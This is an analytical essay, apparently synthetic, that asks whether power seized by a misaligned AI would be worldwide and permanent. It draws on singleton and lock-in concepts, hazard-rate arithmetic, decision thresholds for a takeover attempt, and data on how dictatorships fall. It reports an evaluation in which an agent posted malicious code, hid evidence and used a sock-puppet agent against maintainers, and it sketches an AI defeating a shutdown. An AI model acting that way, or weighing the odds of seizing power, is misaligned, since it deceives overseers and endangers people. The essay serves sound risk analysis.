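# Whether power seized by an AI would be permanent and world-scale

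## The claim that seized power would be total and lasting

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against the will of humans, who cannot take that control back at the time. Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI also assume that a system which seized power would hold it over the whole world and never lose it. Neither assumption follows from the definition. Humans might regain control a year or a century later, and an AI system could control the most important decisions without controlling every country.

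The AI in these arguments is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers or users intended, but it need not be malicious. Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their answers, and a system can learn to get high scores without learning to do what the developers wanted the scores to measure. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) retells a recent case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a public lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub in order to complete a challenge. When human maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

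The argument that AI misbehaviour could lead to takeover rests on a hypothesis about incentives, set out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The hypothesis is that an agent that plans well enough will by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps it pursue whatever objectives it has.

In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to run its research, and the system's goals differ from the intended ones in a way that no test detects. Over some months it helps design its successors, earns money by selling services people want, and gets copies of itself running in data centres in several countries. By the time some officials grow suspicious, the system has human allies, a few of them paid and others sincerely persuaded. When a government tries to shut the data centres down, the public cannot tell whether the machine has gone rogue or the state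 is abusing its powers. (Christiano expects this kind of confusion, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).) The shutdown fails. The system now controls automated factories and weapons, and governments still meet but cannot enforce anything it opposes. This is a takeover, but the scenario leaves open whether the system would still be in charge fifty years later.

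Such a system would need what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough to allow complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that this advantage depends on the situation, so technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

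On 9 November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge the way humans are now, and that anyone trying to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) includes a transcript of the passage and his rough odds, which were about a coin flip over those three years if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published a week later in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. These are estimates of whether a takeover will happen, and Christiano is less exact about how long one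 would last. He told the Toronto audience that it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty", but the interview is headed "It would be hard for humanity to recover", which does not rule out recovery.

### Bostrom's singleton

Much of the thinking about total power goes back to *What is a Singleton?*, a short note by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005). Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must at least be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not meet this standard if independent space colonies existed within reach.

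In other ways the concept is very loose. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also includes cases with no ruler in the ordinary sense. A singleton would exist if all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if a single moral code spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another.

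A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not be a single mind or resemble a bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative or inefficient just because large human organisations often are. This answers one objection to the claim of worldwide rule, that no central office could manage eight billion people. A singleton has to win every contest over its supremacy and control the major features of the world, but it can leave others to run shops and schools.

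He writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". This could happen, he says, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough for the singleton to prevent internal challenges from emerging. Technologies that capable did not exist when he wrote. He also notes that cryptography may make strongly centralised singletons harder to form.

By definition, a singleton can prevent every threat to itself, but it may later lose that ability, so the definition does not guarantee permanence. It does link permanence to worldwide reach. When a state today adopts ruinous policies, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. Bostrom observes that none of these protections would operate inside a bad singleton. An AI system that ruled only half the world would still have neighbours,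 so the case for its power being permanent would be weaker.

### What lock-in means

The usual term for permanence is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that advanced AI could make institutions stable for millions of years. It defines lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about some important feature of humanity's long-run future. The feature is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still having to treat things such as the weather as chance.

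Lock-in does not require a ruler. Human extinction is one of their examples. In another, many independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, after which nobody can ever coordinate the whole civilisation again, so the absence of a singleton is locked in. They worry most about global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count such an episode even if it eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

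The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "lock-in" differently. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he names extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia as the forms it could take. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote a definition from his book in which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". They reject this definition because it depends on who is trying to make the change. For example, an AI ruler might be able to hand power back to humans at any time, but never do so because it does not want to. Change would be impossible for the humans but easy for the ruler, so a definition based on ability leaves it unclear whether this is lock-in. Under a definition based on probability, it is lock-in because the outcome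 is nearly certain.

The philosopher William MacAskill agrees with them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and thinks rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases the word should cover. But the probability definition, as its inventors admit, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society in its present form from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

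For AI takeover, the choice of feature matters at least as much as the choice of definition. One feature of the future is that a particular AI system rules, and another is that humans do not. A different AI might overthrow an AI regime after two centuries without returning any power to humans. If humans had died out by then, they could never regain power, however short-lived the regime. MacAskill thinks that an AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Whether an AI ruler would last and whether humans would ever regain control are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one may be of little use in answering the other.

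### The claim as four premises

With these terms in hand, the assumption that seized power would be total and lasting comes apart into four steps.

1. A misaligned AI system gains a decisive lead over everyone else.
2. It turns that lead into control of the whole world.
3. No human group and no rival AI can afterwards undo that control.
4. The system's goals stay fixed, so that it neither gives the control up nor turns it to some other purpose.

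Writers on the subject often combine the claims about reach and duration. In one premise of Carlsmith's six-premise argument, AI power-seeking scales up to the point of "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity, a phrase that covers both. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects expert statements that also combine them. People who hold what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligent AI to gain a decisive advantage and then maintain an "unassailable world order". Holders of the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control of the AI itself and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. A third group expects AI to have large economic effects but denies that it will let one actor prevail over all others, in effect rejecting the claim of a decisive advantage.

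Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. A misaligned system may never gain a decisive lead, because that also depends on the opposition it faces. Carlsmith points out that the world will probably have much better defences by then than it did in 2021, some of them run by other AI systems. He adds that "better than human" is far from "arbitrarily capable", and calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". People might contain a series of worsening failures and tighten the rules after each.

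Even if an AI gained the lead, it would still have to use it to take control of the world. For a few years after 1945, the United States alone had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. People disagree about how reassuring this precedent is. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting such an advantage, including a reluctance to risk everything on even odds, do not apply to artificial systems. An attempted takeover could also stall partway. Carlsmith considers a system with so many back-up copies that humans could not remove it without destroying all existing computers or shutting down the internet, so they tolerate it within some limited domain. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, but while it lasted the system would have some power without controlling the world.

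Control of the whole world might be complete but brief. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not remain internally stable, because whoever controlled its AI could overturn every other authority, and a backdoor hidden by an engineer might be enough to transfer that control. Their example concerns human rulers. An AI ruler that depends on many other AI systems may face a similar problem, though that needs its own argument. An AI could also keep all its power while its goals changed. Its rule would continue, but what it did with the world, including whether it left humans any say, might change entirely.

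The full claim requires all four premises, so its probability is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones are true. If each of these probabilities were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the full claim would have a probability of about 41%. This kind of arithmetic can mislead. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his own six premises to estimate about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to above 10%. He warns that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that a conclusion can be true even when some of the premises are false.

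Humans could lose power for good even if no AI system gained a decisive lead or became a singleton. Carlsmith imagines many misaligned systems of similar strength competing and bargaining with one another, with humans left out. He notes that no single person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are still powerless relative to humans. If no AI system gains a decisive lead or becomes a singleton, the claim that one system would rule everything forever fails, but that alone does not mean humans would keep power.

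### Why the size of the prize matters

An AI system deciding whether to attempt a takeover would have to compare the attempt with continuing to cooperate. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treats the attempt as something that must be rational from the AI's own perspective, with at least some realistic chance of success and incentives that favour it overall. Those incentives depend on what success would bring. For a system that cares about the far future, secure rule over the whole world might justify an attempt at poor odds, while ten contested years in charge of one region might be worth less than the rewards of cooperating. Permanence also matters to people assessing the risk. Carlsmith's argument reaches existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation, only through permanent disempowerment. A takeover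 that humans reversed after twenty years could kill a great many people but would still leave later generations a future to shape. If a takeover could be reversed, people now would also have a reason to prepare for recovery as well as prevention.

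## What counts as permanent, and how duration changes the value of seized power

Permanent AI rule could mean that any of four things lasts: the particular system in charge, the regime, the values the regime serves, or humanity's loss of control. A regime here is the set of rules that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Just as a monarchy can outlive dozens of kings, an AI regime could outlive its founder if each system handed control to a successor it had built and tested.

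Some of these four things could easily last while others did not. Humans could stay powerless while one AI replaced another, and even a brief AI rule would permanently end human control if it ended in human extinction. The ruler and the regime might last a thousand years while the system's goals shifted a little each decade. An AI could also achieve the goal it seized power for and hand power back after a century, with its values unchanged.

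In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than that of any individual or regime. That ranking is sensible for judging how good the far future will be, but the loss of control matters more to whether people will ever govern themselves again. That loss can become permanent even if no single regime lasts. For example, if ten short-lived AI regimes followed one another and each carried a 10% chance of human extinction, humans would have only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

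The world an AI controls can change even if the AI's values don't. The forum post *Until the stars burn out* describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and creates "suffering subroutines", programs that feel pain, because they help with the work. It later finds that happy programs are more efficient and switches to those. Its goal is the same, but the suffering, which is the part of its rule most people would care about, has ended.

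The harm from a lasting takeover also depends on what would have happened without it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that an action makes a lasting difference only if both the state it brings about and the state that would otherwise have existed tend to persist. He is writing about attempts to improve the far future, but the point also applies to takeovers. If humans were going to lose control to some other AI forty years later, the loss from a takeover that never ends is forty years of self-government, plus any difference between the two rulers.

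### Hazard rates

The simplest way to quantify duration is the hazard rate, h, the chance per year that a surviving regime will end. If h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht), and the average lifetime is 1/h.

If a regime's average lifetime is 220 years, roughly that of empires in the historical record, its hazard rate is about 0.45% a year and its chance of reaching 1,000 years is about 1%. An even chance of reaching a million years would require a hazard rate of about 7 in 10 million per year, some 6,600 times lower. An AI regime a hundred times as stable as an empire would last 22,000 years on average and would have essentially no chance of lasting a million years.

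With a constant hazard rate, a regime that has stood for 500 years is just as likely to fall in the next year as a new one. But nobody knows the hazard rate of an AI regime, and that uncertainty greatly changes the expected duration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI regimes last a million years on average and a 90% chance that they average 220. The expected duration is then about 100,000 years, almost all of it from the 10% case, while the median is only about 180 years. Averaging the two hazard rates first and then calculating the lifetime would give 244 years, which is too low by a factor of about 400.

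Survival would also be evidence of durability. If such a regime reached its thousandth year, the probability that it was the durable kind would have risen from 10% to about 91%, even though the regime itself had not become more durable. Ord (2023) proves a general version of this in *The Lindy Effect*. If the unknown hazard rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the chance of surviving to time t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, far more slowly than it would under exponential decline. This result requires that the rate could be very close to zero. If every AI regime faced at least some fixed minimum risk, the chance of survival would eventually decline exponentially.

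Ord also warns that such averages depend on durations far longer than any observed, which some unforeseen event could cut short. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a poor forecast. A century or two is a better assumption when planning for the typical case, but an estimate of everything at stake has to include the 10%.

Estimates of the rate are little better than guesses. *Until the stars burn out* gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a trillion per year, with about 50% confidence. The upper figure comes from the 99.999% reliability that telephone and computer networks aim for, but the post concedes that this standard measures hours of downtime and does not directly measure permanent failure. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that the AI chooses to end the arrangement. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that any power dominating Earth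 would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not really at issue.

The physicist Richard Gott proposed that, knowing only how long something has lasted, we can predict with 95% confidence that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Ord reports that 94% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day Gott's paper appeared left office within the predicted range. One day into an AI regime, however, the rule would predict that the regime will end within 39 days. A new kind of regime has no track record, so any useful estimate has to be based on the causes that might bring it down.

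### When permanence makes an attempt worthwhile

An AI system that maximises expected value would seize power if

p·V(seize) − (1 − p)·L > V(cooperate)

where p is the chance of success, L is the loss on failure, and each V is a value according to the system's own goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the point that disempowering humanity has expected costs as well as benefits for most final goals, though it also holds that large amounts of power serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts do. Permanence affects the decision mainly by raising V(seize), and how far it does so depends on how the system values the future.

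Suppose a year of ruling the world is worth one unit. For an AI that discounts the future at 1% a year, eternal rule is worth 100 units and a guaranteed century of rule is worth 63. For an AI that does not discount, a century is worth 100 units and a million years is worth a million. Suppose also that cooperation is worth 10 units to either AI and that a failed attempt to seize power loses it 10. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which each AI would make the attempt.

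| Expected length of rule | AI that discounts at 1% a year | AI that does not discount |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 years | 27% | 18% |
| 220 years on average | 25% | 9% |
| 10% chance of a million years on average, otherwise 220 | 24% | 0.02% |
| A million years on average | 18% | 0.002% |

Permanence makes the discounting AI somewhat bolder. The AI that doesn't discount would gamble on a 1 in 50,000 chance of success if it expected its rule to be permanent, and on a chance of about 1 in 5,000 if it saw only a 10% chance that its rule would be durable. These thresholds depend on how long the AI believes its rule would last, so a mistaken belief in permanence would be as dangerous before any takeover attempt as a correct one.

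These thresholds are so low partly because the reward for cooperating stays small. If humans could credibly promise the AI that doesn't discount the future 1% of the world's resources for the same million years, cooperation would be worth 10,000 units, and the AI would need about a 1% chance of success to justify trying to seize power. A lasting offer can therefore offset some of the appeal of lasting power, provided the AI believes humans will be able to honor it.

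Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes permanence in a related model. An agent earns the same reward at every step, and humans may shut it down at any step with a fixed probability. The agent can instead confront them and lose some reward once, after which it can never be shut down. If the agent values each step at 99% of the one before and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps' reward and taking over is worth 99 before that loss is subtracted, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' reward to take over. A less patient agent, which values each step at 90% of the one before and faces a 10% risk, would give up less than four.

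Much of that willingness to sacrifice depends on assuming that the seized power is permanent. If each step is a year and the new regime lasts 220 years on average, the largest sacrifice the patient agent would accept falls from 49 to about 18. If the regime is as likely to fall each year as the agent was to be shut down, the agent gains nothing by taking over. These figures also assume that takeover is certain to succeed. If failure meant shutdown, even an attempt that required no sacrifice would need better than a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile for a permanent regime, and about 74% for one that lasted 220 years on average. Saklakov shows that when an AI would lose by fighting, humans can rationally leave it running and peace can be stable. An AI that doubted it could hold power might be in that position without being well aligned.

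These calculations all treat every year of rule as equally valuable before discounting, but an AI that expanded into space would control more each year. In one of Tarsney's models, a civilisation spreads outward at a steady speed, so the number of stars it can use grows roughly with the cube of time. Events that wipe out the effect of an earlier action arrive at a constant yearly rate, which works mathematically like a discount rate. Where most of the value comes from expansion, cutting that rate to a tenth multiplies the total value by up to ten thousand. For the AI that discounts at 1% a year, cubic growth starting on the day of the takeover would put only about 2% of the value of eternal rule in the first century. That AI would want a long reign, but not an endless one, because it would collect 99% of the value in about a thousand years.

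Permanence matters most to an AI that wants as much of something as possible over all time, values the distant future as much as the present, and never reaches a point where more stops being better. For goals like that, *AGI and Lock-in* calls long-term stability "a critical purchase". Permanence also matters to an AI that wants to preserve some state of affairs indefinitely, even if it doesn't want to expand. It matters little to an AI that discounts the future steeply, or that would be satisfied by a fixed quantity or a single deed. Such an AI might still attempt a takeover. For example, an AI that wanted only to stop its developers from changing a score due next week would need control for just a week, but it could kill a great many people in that time.

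How long a ruler expects to last may also affect how it treats its subjects. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, adapts an old argument about bandits and kings to an AI that has no rivals and cares nothing for human welfare. If the AI seizes everything people produce, they have less reason to produce next year. Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 units in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 40 every year. The AI does better by taxing if it values next year's income at more than two-thirds of this year's. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would probably be that patient. He warns that building AIs with short time horizons, which some researchers propose to reduce power-seeking, could make those that gain power more predatory.

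A patient AI that expected to be overthrown soon would have the same reason to plunder as an impatient one. So in this model, secure rule is better for the people living under it, even though it prolongs their loss of control. But this holds only if people are worth taxing. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that even an AI that is better than humans at everything may gain by leaving routine work to them. That stops being true once the land and energy people use would produce more without them, and then patience gives the AI no reason to keep them alive.

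### Whether stability arrives sooner or later

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to expect permanence even if no early regime achieves it. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, it has a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years and a 99.995% chance within ten thousand.

This argument works only if the yearly chance of reaching a stable state stays fixed, or at least doesn't shrink too quickly. If the chance were 1% this year and halved every year after that, the total chance of ever reaching one would stay below 2%. The essay replies that if stable states become permanently unlikely, then something has already stabilised. That is right, but the only stable fact might be that nobody can take over the world.

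A bigger difficulty for the claim about AI takeover is that the argument doesn't show which stable state would come first. If an AI regime had a 0.1% chance each year of making itself unshakeable and, until then, a 0.45% chance each year of falling, it would fall first about 82% of the time. The argument is therefore good evidence that some feature of the future will become permanent, but weak evidence that this feature will be rule by the AI that first seized power. Human extinction is also a stable state, and unlike a regime, it needs no upkeep.

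A ruler might improve its odds of lasting by securing its power in stages. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a dominant power could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use those decades to secure a few centuries. It would not need all the technology or resources at the outset, and it could put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the threshold at which a regime can keep extending its hold in this way. In his example, leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40.

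How well this works depends on whether the risk shrinks from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, starting at 10 years, and the ruler has a 90% chance of staying in power through each one. Its chance of lasting the 17 periods needed to pass a million years is about 17%. That is far better than an empire's chance, but it still falls towards zero as the periods continue. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81%. In Ord's terms, a regime has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard, added up over all future time, is finite.

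Each period would therefore have to make the next one safer as well as longer. An AI that could study and improve its own security might manage this for a while, since it could learn from every failed challenge. But a flaw from the first decade could persist in every later version, and doubling the length of a period doubles the time in which the flaw could be discovered. The argument makes very long rule plausible for a ruler that survives its early years, but it doesn't show that the ruler will survive them.

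### Calendar years and the speed of events

These hazard rates are all per calendar year, which may be the wrong unit. Wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and new technology, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that faster thinking would speed up both. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In their illustration, which replays the years after 1925 at ten times the speed, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. If everything that brings regimes down sped up tenfold, a regime's average life would fall from 220 years to 22, and its chance of lasting a century would be about 1%.

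Not everything would speed up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and their institutions would not keep pace, and compare the effect to living through the twentieth century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Threats to an AI ruler from other AI systems or new weapons might therefore arrive at machine speed, while human conspirators fell further behind and volcanic eruptions became no more frequent. The hazard rate per calendar year is the sum of these risks, and only some of them scale with the speed of technology.

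The rush of inventions might also end. MacAskill argues that once a civilisation has discovered most of what there is to discover, new inventions stop threatening the power of whoever is in charge. *Until the stars burn out* likewise predicts that an AI's risk of losing power would be highest at the start, when the AI is weak and may have competitors, then low for a very long time, and higher again if the AI meets other civilisations. An AI regime might face several centuries' worth of upheaval in its first few decades, and comparatively little after that.

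An AI may also discount the future by the time it experiences rather than by calendar time. If it thinks a hundred times faster than people and discounts at 1% per year of its own experience, 63% of the value it places on ruling forever would fall within the first calendar year. It would value ten calendar years of rule almost as much as permanent rule.

For the people an AI ruled, ordinary years would still be the right measure of duration. After about a century of AI rule, hardly anyone alive would remember living under a human government, unless medicine had greatly lengthened human lives. This would be true even if one AI had replaced another many times.

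## How long dictatorships last and what ends them

No AI has ruled a country, so the closest evidence on how long seized power lasts comes from human dictators. The comparison is imperfect, since dictators grow old and depend on other people. But political scientists have recorded when hundreds of dictators lost power and who removed them.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

How long a dictatorship lasts depends on what counts as its end. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him and the same group went on ruling. Protests drove out the shah of Iran in 1979, but clerics then set up a new autocracy with a different elite. Protests also drove Zine El Abidine Ben Ali out of Tunisia in 2011, and some of his former supporters helped move the country towards democracy.

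*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents a data set that separates these three outcomes. It covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. In the data set, a regime ends when its basic rules change, whether or not democracy follows. For example, current or former military officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, but the data set divides those years among three regimes: an alliance of populist officers and civilians, a junta of senior commanders, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer. An unbroken run of years without democracy is called a "spell" of autocracy, and it can contain several regimes.

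| What is measured | What ends it | Typical length | Number in Iran, 1925–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The ruler loses power | About 7 years (average) | 4 |
| Regime | The rules about who can lead change | 14 years (median) | 2 |
| Spell of autocracy | Democracy | 23 or 28 years (median), depending on the data set | 1 |

Confusing these measures has misled researchers. An influential earlier study concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that its data recorded only spells, so its finding was that crises do not bring democracy. Its results would not have included a crisis that replaced one dictatorship with another.

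About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy, so the fall of a ruler is weak evidence that the people have regained power. Democracy became a more likely outcome after the Cold War, when about two-thirds of breakdowns in party dictatorships and half of those in one-man dictatorships led to it. But those countries had many democracies to imitate and to ask for help.

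How long a dictatorship lasts depends heavily on its type. Military regimes, in which a group of officers can restrain the leader, and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, both lasted a median of eight years. Dominant-party dictatorships and monarchies lasted much longer, about as long as whole spells of autocracy. In any given year, a military regime had about a 13% chance of ending and a monarchy about 2%.

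A regime with a constant 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average and has about a 14% chance of reaching a century. The 14-year median for all autocratic regimes implies about a 5% chance of falling each year, which gives less than a 1% chance of reaching a century. Even the monarchies fell at more than four times the rate of empires with an average lifespan of 220 years. Their record probably makes monarchy look safer than it is, because most of them had already survived the upheavals that followed the Second World War.

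These figures also depend on how large a change must be to count as the end of a regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) set a lower threshold in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which catalogues more than 1,900 regimes, democracies included, between 1789 and 2016. Where the two data sets overlap, they find 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues find 487, so their regimes are about half as long on average. Geddes and colleagues count the shah's Iran as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, because an elected prime minister had held real power in between.

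Their longer record also shows that regimes tend to fall in waves. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. Between 1880 and the First World War, the figure was between 1% and 5% in a given year, and breakdowns have been relatively rare since 1995. Low income, slow or negative growth, and a mixture of democratic and autocratic institutions all predicted breakdown. A constant hazard rate is therefore only a rough summary, because a regime's risk in a bad year can be many times its risk in a quiet one.

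### Who removes dictators

Regime insiders have overthrown far more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of the 303, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 leaders stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

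Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so his 205 coups include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. He leaves out leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. The 68% is therefore the share of irregular exits that were coups, and the share of all dictators who fall to insiders must be lower.

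Insiders are dangerous to a dictator because he cannot govern alone. He needs generals, police chiefs and officials, and the forces that can crush a revolt for him can also overthrow him. Bargains between a ruler and these allies are hard to keep because no court can enforce them and either side may turn to violence. The allies' only real protection against a ruler who takes more than his share is the threat to replace him.

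A ruler can try to reduce this danger by keeping his army weak. Ben Ali, who had ousted his predecessor from inside the regime in 1987, kept Tunisia's army small and poorly equipped. That may have protected him from his generals, but it did not save him from the protests of 2011. Rulers who face large, organised and potentially violent opposition are less able to keep their armies weak, because only an army can defeat such opposition. An army that knows it is indispensable can demand money and influence.

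Even in a popular uprising, soldiers can decide the outcome. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and a crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. Once the protests had spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife. The army's refusal left him defenceless, although Svolik uses the case to illustrate the threat from the masses.

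Control of weapons is not enough to keep power. Military regimes survive for less time than either democracies or other autocracies, according to *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014). Their leaders also lose office more often, usually to fellow officers. The officers often negotiate a return to barracks when political quarrels threaten to split the army or a crisis brings people onto the streets. Regimes whose military founders later created a civilian party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. Part of that difference may arise because rulers who are already secure find it easier to build a party.

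Some dictators become too powerful for their allies to remove. In Svolik's account, a ruler who begins as first among equals can take power from the others a little at a time. Each time, the allies have to decide whether to risk a rebellion that might fail, and if they let him get away with it, they become less able to stop him later. If, for illustration, he needed to succeed five times with a 70% chance each time, about one ruler in six would get there. Svolik also expects this outcome to be rare. Such a ruler has little to fear from his inner circle, so his rule is less likely to end in any given year, and when it does end, the cause is usually something else. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

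What dictators expect to happen to them after losing office affects how hard they cling to power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in party dictatorships. A dictator who expects to be killed has little reason to negotiate, and force ended more than 80% of personalist regimes. Fewer than one in five breakdowns brought about by force led to democracy, compared with almost three-quarters of the others. These comparisons don't control for other differences between countries, so they do not prove that force itself prevented democracy.

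### Succession in totalitarian states

Totalitarian rulers want to remake how people think and live, as well as stay in power. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks it was mostly luck that such regimes didn't last longer, though he admits that there are few cases and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as only one. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their hold on power was very secure even while their policies were starving millions of people. Reform came later, under better conditions, when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

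Caplan concludes that succession is the weak point. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. This demoralised believers, who heard from their own party that Stalin had been a tyrant. Later leaders suppressed the discussion, but they were running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control. China changed faster. Deng Xiaoping won power soon after Mao's death and in effect privatised farming. Caplan believes the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hard-liners for the top post, and that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing everyone he suspected of sharing Deng's views.

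In his view, successors softened mainly because free countries existed alongside theirs. People in those countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this. A regime can cut itself off, as Albania did and North Korea has, and produce a few generations of leaders with little exposure to foreign ideas. But it then stops learning from abroad, and its neighbours may eventually grow strong enough to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

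Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. The gap between those two figures shows how much he thinks permanence depends on worldwide reach. A rough calculation by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at less than 1% over about the next century. Both Caplan's 5% and this figure are little more than guesses.

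Svolik's work suggests a different reason why successors softened. Stalin's colleagues had lived at his mercy, and they were safer under a leader who killed fewer people. If fear of one another mattered more than envy of the West, a totalitarian state would tend to soften after its founder's death even if it had no neighbours. North Korea fits Caplan's explanation better, since it has had little contact with the outside world and its system has survived two successions. But power passed from father to son both times, which may have made a break less likely, so this case is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

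### Would a dictator who never aged rule forever?

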